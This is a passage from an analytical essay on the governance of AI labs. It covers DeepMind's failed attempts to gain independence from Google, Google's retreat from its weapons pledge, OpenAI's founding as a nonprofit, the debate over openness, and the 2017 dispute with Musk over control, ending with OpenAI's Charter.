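The most ambitious idea was a "global interest company", which would serve humanity as a whole. English law has no such category, and the closest is probably a company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use. It has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. If DeepMind had become a company of this kind, Alphabet could have licensed its technology or held seats on its board, but would no longer have owned DeepMind.

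A company without shareholders still needs someone to appoint its directors, and independent trustees would have filled that role. Like the ethics board, they would have had a say over what happened to AGI. But their authority could have come from the company's own constitution, and if it let them choose directors and veto constitutional changes, Alphabet couldn't have removed them.

None of these designs solved DeepMind's funding problem. In 2017 it earned £54 million from other Alphabet companies and spent £200 million on staff. If nobody had owned DeepMind, it would still have needed Alphabet to pay most of its bills, even though Alphabet might one day not be allowed to use the technology. Alphabet's directors would have had trouble explaining this to stockholders. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together held most of the votes in Alphabet and could have pushed the arrangement through,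 but according to the review of Mallaby's book, they were not active enough in the company to offset Pichai's focus on the nearer term.

In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. Olson broke the story a month later in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had sought a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The founders had asked for people who could overrule Google, but Hassabis said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Suleyman sat on Google's review board, but by then he had left DeepMind for a job at Google.

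The Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) guessed that Google wanted to control the technology, noting that Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future. This is plausible, since Alphabet would have had more to give up as DeepMind's research improved.

Olson wrote both the Journal's report and *Supremacy*, so they aren't independent evidence. The report is mainly about Google's refusal. In the book, Olson puts more of the responsibility on the founders, arguing that Hassabis and Altman wanted to get ahead, needed big companies' resources to do it, and ended up handing those companies control. Google also keeps control in Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong reviewer describes it, but Mallaby is kinder to Hassabis and harder on Pichai, who comes across as short-sighted about AI during a tense period around 2017.

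### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up, as Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023).

Hassabis gained staff and influence inside Google by running the combined unit, Google DeepMind, but he now had to deliver Gemini, the family of models that Google's AI products depend on. The merger also made the old safeguard harder to apply. If Google DeepMind builds AGI, people from both groups will probably have worked on it, and it won't be obvious which part is the "core AGI technology" of the company that signed the agreement.

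In April 2026 Hassabis told an audience that the people making AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." (Fortune, 2026). In August he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reports to Pichai as a senior vice president. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said power was moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Google may well intend to keep this promise, but it can withdraw it, as it could earlier ones.

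### Google's weapons pledge

The limit on military use had a similar history. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. This public pledge covered the whole company and was separate from the condition in DeepMind's sale. Google could change it without anyone else's consent, and in February 2025 it removed the passage. Hassabis, who had obtained the condition in the sale, co-signed the blog post that defended the new principles. The post argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

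This is a serious argument, because a democracy whose best developers refuse to help may be less safe if hostile states will use AI in their armies anyway. But the competition was foreseeable in 2014, and a promise to stay out of military work is only useful if it holds when there are strong reasons to break it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after arguing against it internally for months. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". A group in London launched a union bid in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.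 The deal is hard to reconcile with a ban on military uses of DeepMind's work, unless the ban had lapsed or didn't cover what the merged unit makes.

### What DeepMind got in return

DeepMind's research needed a huge amount of computing power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016, had to play the equivalent of thousands of human years. Google paid for that and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper win a Nobel prize in 2024. Hodson concluded in 2019 that Google had so far not interfered much. OpenAI and Anthropic still have to look for funding, while Hassabis could get it from DeepMind's parent company, a contrast that Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws from Mallaby's book.

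There is also a safety argument for being part of Google. A well-funded laboratory can spend years on research that no customer wants, and can hold back a product without worrying about its next round of investment. If its rivals are going to build AGI anyway, a cautious person with Google's resources may do more good than one who stays independent and falls behind.

This worked best while Google felt secure. After ChatGPT came out, Google's wealth didn't keep it out of the race, because a competitor was threatening the business that produced that wealth. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks to catch up. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026, he set up a public benefit corporation, in which Google is investing. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times the corporation might make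 decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

### A promise from an owner with all the votes

DeepMind is an ordinary British company. In their 2024 statement, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, its directors report that they acted to promote the company's long-term success, as British law generally requires. A shareholder with more than half the votes in such a company can dismiss any director. If Google broke a contract with DeepMind, DeepMind's directors would have to sue, and Google could replace them first. Google could also have its subsidiary agree to change the contract.

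The founders could have protected themselves by signing the agreement personally or by giving an outsider the right to enforce it. Even then, someone would have had to sue one of the world's richest companies over a secret document and persuade a judge that a particular system was AGI.

In practice, the promises rested on Google's need to keep the founders and their staff happy. Hodson pointed out that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook. This leverage probably explains why DeepMind had so much freedom in its first years, but it weakened as Google built up its own research and AI became too valuable to leave alone. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the date on which the founders could leave with their full payout by two years, to about 2021. Google ended the talks that year, though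 the timing may be a coincidence. Staff protests had forced Google to retreat from military work in 2018, but by May 2026 a Fortune headline described the staff's leverage as limited.

A promise like this protects the seller for as long as the buyer needs the seller's cooperation. It offers the least protection once the technology is valuable enough to fight over, the situation the ethics board was meant for. The founders would have been better protected if an independent trust had kept a special share in DeepMind, with the right to appoint directors and veto changes to the agreement. Google might have refused, or paid less. But the founders had more bargaining power in 2013, when they still owned a company that both Google and Facebook wanted, than they ever had afterward.

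## Why OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit

Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", but the staff could earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Altman added that they would obey all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

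### The private plan

Altman sent a fuller proposal in June, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wanted the new laboratory to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed safest to him. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

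The plan kept AGI away from Google's shareholders, but it gave final authority to five technology entrepreneurs, and Altman suggested no way for anyone else to overrule or replace them. He was more careful about the researchers' motives, proposing to pay them a salary plus stock in Y Combinator's start-ups so that they could become rich regardless of what they built. Researchers who own part of an AI company gain if it releases a product early, and this arrangement would have removed much of that temptation.

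By November Altman wanted a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. He also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This was the founders' most concrete plan for preventing an accident, but it isn't in the bylaws that took effect in January 2016. Those bylaws, which OpenAI attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed as a charity in California, allow up to seven directors, who elect and remove one another. The form lists four directors and officers, and Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz aren't among them.

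Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure. Three weeks before the launch he wrote that it "doesn't seem optimal", because combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. A decade later OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders had believed a public charity would be "the most effective vehicle" for their mission. That may be what they eventually agreed on, but it leaves out Musk's objection.

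### What the founders told the public

OpenAI became a Delaware nonprofit corporation on 8 December 2015. Under its certificate of incorporation, its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that benefits the public, which it "will seek to open source" "when applicable". The corporation has no stock, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or a government. These terms directly address the fear that someone would get rich from AGI. They don't mention safety, so an attorney general enforcing them would have trouble showing that OpenAI had violated them by being careless.

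The founders announced the laboratory three days later. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both accidents and misuse. They wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

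Musk and Altman had exchanged blunter drafts of the opening that week. Musk wrote that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated", and Altman that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In the final version they called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy published the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible". The words about safety may have disappeared very early, because Scott Alexander's quotation from 17 December also omits them.

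The announcement named no rival, but Altman named Google in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* quotes. He contrasted OpenAI with for-profit companies "like a Google" and said that everyone would be able to use its work, instead of "just Google". In private, the founders were much more agitated about competing with Google. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day they raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

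The fear was probably real, at least in Musk's case, but it was also useful. Musk had little to gain from exaggerating his distress to Greg Brockman, who was already OpenAI's chief technology officer. But Musk also told Altman that "the whole point" of the announcement was to attract talent, and Altman's first email was a pitch to a rich man who already feared AI. The journalist Ronan Farrow said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that telling people your product is terrifying is a very good sales pitch, and an even better one for recruiting.

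OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016 and received it in November. The application stated OpenAI's goal in the same words as the announcement, according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News. OpenAI also told the tax authorities that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies or for "any role in developing commercial products or equipment", and intended to make its research freely available. It planned to train an AI to play many different games, build a robot that does housework and develop software that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language.

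Two weeks after the date of the application, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. Musk said the terms made him nauseous. According to Transformer, he thought it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing. OpenAI was less than a year old and already needed help from one of the large companies it was supposed to be an alternative to. The terms didn't contradict the application, though, because buying computing at a discount isn't a joint venture.

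### Testing the argument

The founders never wrote their case down as a formal argument, but it amounts to something like this:

1. Someone will build AGI, even if the founders don't.
2. Unless a new competitor appears, Google will probably be first.
3. A single company that controlled AGI would be dangerous, because nobody could counteract its misuse or its mistakes.
4. A laboratory without shareholders would be more careful and share the benefits more widely.
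5. Such a laboratory could attract enough people and money to compete.

The conclusion is that the founders should start a nonprofit laboratory and try to build AGI before Google does.

Altman gave no reason in his email for thinking that AI was unstoppable. A few months earlier, he had called for heavy regulation, which might have slowed everyone down. In June, however, he advised Musk to delay a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was running. Even if nobody can stop AI, a new competitor can make it arrive sooner or with less testing.

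Google had more money and staff than OpenAI. In 2017, its subsidiary DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, while OpenAI reported gross receipts of about $33 million. When OpenAI launched, Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* described Facebook and several universities as also dominant in the field. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year.

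It is also unclear how much closer Google's money had brought DeepMind to AGI. Musk guessed in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that big computer clusters mattered less than top people. He was right that DeepMind wasn't about to build AGI, but he underrated the importance of computing power. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of it.

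*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI makes DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a credible competitor and therefore a reason to hurry. The post also argues that unknown groups could build on OpenAI's published research and might spend nothing on safety, whereas DeepMind spent at least something.

How much danger OpenAI's founding added depends partly on how many competitors there already were. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suppose that skimping on safety can help a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability (µ = 1), that each team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A developer with no rivals can then be completely safe, and adding a second raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Adding a fifth team to four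 raises it only from 75% to 80%. So if Google was effectively alone in 2015, starting OpenAI was reckless by this measure, but if Facebook, Microsoft and China's Baidu were serious competitors, one more laboratory added much less risk.

A newcomer could help if it made the teams care less about who wins. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, lower than with four teams and an enmity of 1. A nonprofit that promised to share AGI with everyone, including its rivals, could plausibly have reduced enmity. But the founders would have had to persuade DeepMind to accept an OpenAI victory at a time when Musk was writing that a DeepMind victory would be a disaster.

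The nonprofit form was a good safeguard against domination by shareholders. OpenAI had no shareholders to demand an early product, and no company could buy it as Google had bought DeepMind. But in *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that things can still go wrong without a financial incentive, and asked who gets to define a good outcome for all.

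Lin was right about the incentive, because lost profit is only one reason to fear a rival's victory. Musk had no shares in OpenAI, yet he asked for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. A nonprofit can turn down money for a dangerous product, but its legal form doesn't stop it from rushing when its leaders believe the world will suffer if they lose.

### The billion-dollar pledge

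In the announcement, OpenAI said its funders had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman and Brockman; the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel; and Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm, YC Research.

Brockman and Altman originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman in November 2015 that they needed "a much bigger number" to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

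The nonprofit received far less than was pledged. OpenAI says Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* gives a similar total from tax filings, $133.2 million up to 2021, or about 13% of the pledge. It also reports that YC Research never donated anything.

The yearly figures are consistent with this. OpenAI reported gross receipts of $13.8 million for 2016 and $31.9 million for 2019, and these can include income other than donations. In 2018 it aimed to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which covered Altman's testimony in the lawsuit. One of the largest grants, $30 million in 2017, came from Open Philanthropy, which supports a lot of work on AI safety and wasn't on the original list of funders.

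Most of the $1 billion in the announcement seems to have depended on a promise Musk made in an email. With about $90 million coming from other donors, he would have had to provide roughly $900 million. In his own lawsuit, he puts his contribution at about $44 million, as The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* notes. The announcement didn't exactly misstate the funding, since it added that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. The founders had avoided answering to shareholders, but they depended on a donor who could stop paying whenever he liked, and Musk stopped in 2017.

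### The openness dispute

OpenAI's name came from its plan to share AI in order to prevent domination. Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

Scott Alexander warned that openness favours whoever is least careful, and compared OpenAI's founders to people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, though a small error in building it destroys half the world, and send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Alexander was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom would take this approach. After talking to some people in the field, he suspected the founders were desperate, because careless teams were moving so fast that a careful one might need a risky strategy, such as winning over academics and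 open-source programmers, to keep up.

On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Alexander's essay to Musk. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it published the email, but he is widely believed to be Demis Hassabis. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might well increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but the argument came from Alexander, who had no AI lab of his own.

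Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and within an hour Sutskever had largely conceded the point. If AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

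This was a sensible response to Alexander, but it differed from what Altman had told Levy three weeks earlier. The founders gave the press part of the new position in March 2016, when Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits" of its research. He didn't mention recruitment. The tax application that September still promised to make research freely available, without Sutskever's qualification.

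*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) is the most thorough treatment of whether AI should be developed openly. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for their comments on it. He distinguished the control problem of getting AI to do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting whoever has AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise AI. But it also brings competitors closer together, which makes the control problem harder. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, or makes it run a hundred times slower, a leader whose rivals have the same designs can't do it without losing its lead.

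Altman had hoped that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Bostrom replied that the AIs might not stay under human control, and that if every laboratory starts from the same published code, all the systems may share the same flaw.

Publishing might not even have weakened Google. Bostrom offers a simple model in which building AI requires, say, five key ideas, and one researcher has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea in the time available. A researcher working alone and in secret has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five. A team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea and about a 12% chance of finding them all, so it is almost 12,000 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the team is just 6.5 times as likely to find it. Openness therefore removes much of a big laboratory's advantage. But once everyone has the ideas, success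 depends more on who has the most computers, and in 2016 Google had far more than OpenAI. Sharing ideas would have hurt Google most if ideas were scarce and computing power was plentiful, but OpenAI soon found that it was badly short of computing power.

Openness had defenders too. Bill Hibbard, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), wanted overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Part of his reply to Alexander concerned how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If it needs a lot, a careless stranger can't just download the plans and switch it on, though a careless corporation or government still can. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear concentrated power over AGI.

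Bostrom thought some kinds of openness were much safer than others. He thought developers should share methods for controlling AI and be open about their goals, and that outsiders who study a system may notice dangers its builders would rather not see. He also accepted that publishing ordinary research early on probably does little harm, because the ideas would spread anyway before AGI arrived. That supports the first half of Sutskever's plan. But a laboratory that can stop sharing at the critical moment hasn't committed to sharing AGI, so its early openness can't reassure people who fear that it will keep AGI for itself. They would have to trust the people in charge of OpenAI to give away the benefits later, and under the bylaws those people chose their own successors.

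## The 2017 dispute over who would control OpenAI

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that it should become a company, and then fell out over which of them would run it. Most of what the public knows about the argument comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 over OpenAI's later shift toward seeking profit. A jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether his co-founders had betrayed the nonprofit. By then emails, call notes and a private journal had become public, though each side had chosen passages that helped its case.

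### Why donations looked hopeless

Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that clusters of computers mattered less than top people. In June 2017 he explained that a big cluster used to be good mainly for running many experiments at once. This wasn't much of an advantage, so a university could keep up with Google. Now researchers could join hundreds of chips together and run a single experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever thought this meant a cluster had to be 10 to 100 times bigger than before to be competitive.

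In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips in place of OpenAI's 600, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. The new chips would cost at most $12 million to buy and up to $6 million to run for a year. OpenAI could afford that, since it took in about $33 million in 2017. But he expected spending to grow exponentially, to a total of just under $10 billion, about 300 times that year's income.

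The founders disagreed about how much they could raise. Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, noted in September that Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was sure only of a path to tens of millions. Musk was more pessimistic, saying in November that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion, according to Brockman's journal.

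Even the optimists' estimates were far below what Sutskever thought AGI would cost. The founders' conclusion follows if OpenAI had to build AGI itself. Donations could have funded a laboratory that only studied safety, but the founders didn't think it would have enough influence.

The founders considered merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and setting up an ordinary corporation beside the nonprofit. Brockman also tentatively planned a "government project" at an unknown date. Notes of a September call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), show that Sutskever disliked the ordinary corporation because it would not be "beholden" to the mission. He preferred a new company with the mission built in. Musk agreed, and said he had never heard of a "B-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation, until Altman mentioned it. Musk wanted to keep the nonprofit "in some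 form".

In his lawsuit, Musk quoted himself as saying on this call that he wanted something "essentially philanthropic", but he left out the part about a B-corp or C-corp. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on 15 September. So Musk was willing to have a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, but this doesn't show whether he would have accepted one that other people controlled.

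### Musk's terms

Musk wanted to be chief executive, own more than half the shares and control the first board. Messages between Brockman and Zilis describe him as "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50–60%. Altman testified that an early figure for the stake was 90%, DW reported. Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters. OpenAI says Musk said on one call that he didn't care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

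He set out the board in an email on 13 September. Investors in the first round, who would mostly be Musk, would appoint four directors, though he didn't expect to fill those seats at once. Holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as later investors and independent directors joined:

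| Size of board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

He called 25% his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

Musk may have meant this, but his rules didn't guarantee it. Adding a director required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so Musk's four appointees could block any newcomer and keep their majority for as long as he liked. The other three directors could also block newcomers, but doing so would have preserved his control.

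Two weeks earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a firmer commitment. Zilis's notes in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that they would accept near-total control by Musk at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that power would be spread out after two or three years, whatever happened to the three of them. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

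According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman told the jury that Musk became so angry when the others rejected his terms at one August meeting that he stormed around the table. Brockman said he thought Musk was going to hit him.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman had been about to commit to the deal. They wrote that they had kept their worries to themselves because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners, and that it had seemed "hubristic" to think about what would happen if they succeeded.

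They first objected that Musk's proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had also said he needed the title of chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They concluded that control mattered a great deal to him and that he might decide to keep it once the company was making real progress.

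Musk had apparently told Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual. DeepMind's founders lost their leverage over Google in much the same way.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also said they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk himself "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that avoided this possibility.

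This argument holds even if Musk was entirely sincere, because he could have changed his mind or died. Altman testified that when he asked what would happen to control after Musk's death, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A promise from Musk would have given little assurance about what an heir would do.

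The email's weak point is that it didn't describe an alternative. Someone has to be able to make decisions, and a board that chooses its own members can also end up following one person. Sutskever and Brockman thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and admitted that they were much worse in that role. If they were right, Musk's departure would remove the main counterbalance to Altman.

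They also wrote that they couldn't fully trust Altman's judgment because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and for thinking their shares were good enough that they didn't need to worry about control. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, presented a line from Brockman's journal from August 2017: "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" The line supports Musk's claim that Brockman wanted to get rich, but Brockman admitted much the same thing in an email to Musk a month after writing it.

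Musk answered the email in nine minutes. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. They could leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop paying until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" funding their start-up for free. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages had seemed inconsistent and at times childish, and that he needed ten days away to think.

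### Brockman's journal and Musk's departure

In October, according to OpenAI, Zilis relayed Musk's conditions for recommitting to the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats, and he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for a time and not to poach staff, but they never agreed.

In his journal for 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He admitted that they wanted Musk out, and expected Musk to say, correctly, that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

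Molo emphasized these lines. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why he and his colleagues must not accept Musk's conditions and then break them, and that they didn't remove Musk from the board. The fuller text supports this reading, but it also shows that while Musk was still a director, Brockman knew what he would object to. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If there was no such promise, that may be partly because Brockman was careful not to make one.

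The founders next considered raising the $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says Musk backed the idea in mid-January 2018. Members of the safety team objected, and by the end of the month Musk had rejected it because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent him a proposal to fund OpenAI's research through Tesla. Karpathy argued that OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete, and that if it kept publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He thought a new product would take years and distract the researchers. But Tesla already made cars, and if OpenAI helped it finish a self-driving system in two or three years, the extra sales could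 pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, calling Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

By OpenAI's account, Tesla would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately. OpenAI would also have become part of a listed company with one dominant figure, as DeepMind already had. Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission. The staff didn't want to move to Tesla, and Musk said goodbye to them on 20 February.

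Musk and Altman told the jury different reasons for Musk's departure. Musk said his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Altman said Musk had lost faith in OpenAI's prospects, and pointed to an email in which Musk gave it a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without drastic change, Quartz (2026) reported. Musk sent that email in December 2018, ten months after leaving, so his message of 31 January is better evidence for Altman's version. Neither man described a dispute over whether OpenAI should make a profit.

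### The Charter

OpenAI still had no new structure when Altman sent Musk a draft of its Charter on 2 April 2018. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour, and OpenAI published the Charter that month. Parts of the Charter resemble an email Brockman sent Musk on 31 January. Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and said OpenAI should keep it by owing its fiduciary duty to humanity and refusing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

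The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". The promise covers how people use AGI and doesn't limit anyone's shares, votes or board seats, so Musk's terms of the previous September wouldn't clearly have broken it. A court would also have to decide how much concentration is undue. Helping a president cancel an election would surely count, but selling the same system to most of the world's large companies might not.

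The Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" sounds more like law. A fiduciary has to act in someone else's interest, and that person can usually sue. Humanity can't sue, and its members want different things. OpenAI's directors already had to serve its charitable purpose, so the statement added little while OpenAI had no investors. If later investors agreed in writing that the Charter came before their returns, directors could turn down profit without fear of a lawsuit from them, but the public would be no more able to force directors to do so.

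The most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if the project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that would gladly help the winner has little reason to skimp on safety, and if its rivals believe it would help, they may be able to slow down too. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify for its help. Seven months earlier, two of its founders had written that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, so DeepMind, the likeliest winner at the time, would probably not have qualified. OpenAI would also have to judge the progress of a competitor that keeps its best work secret. The Charter also commits OpenAI to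 staying at the cutting edge, which gives its leaders a respectable reason to keep competing.

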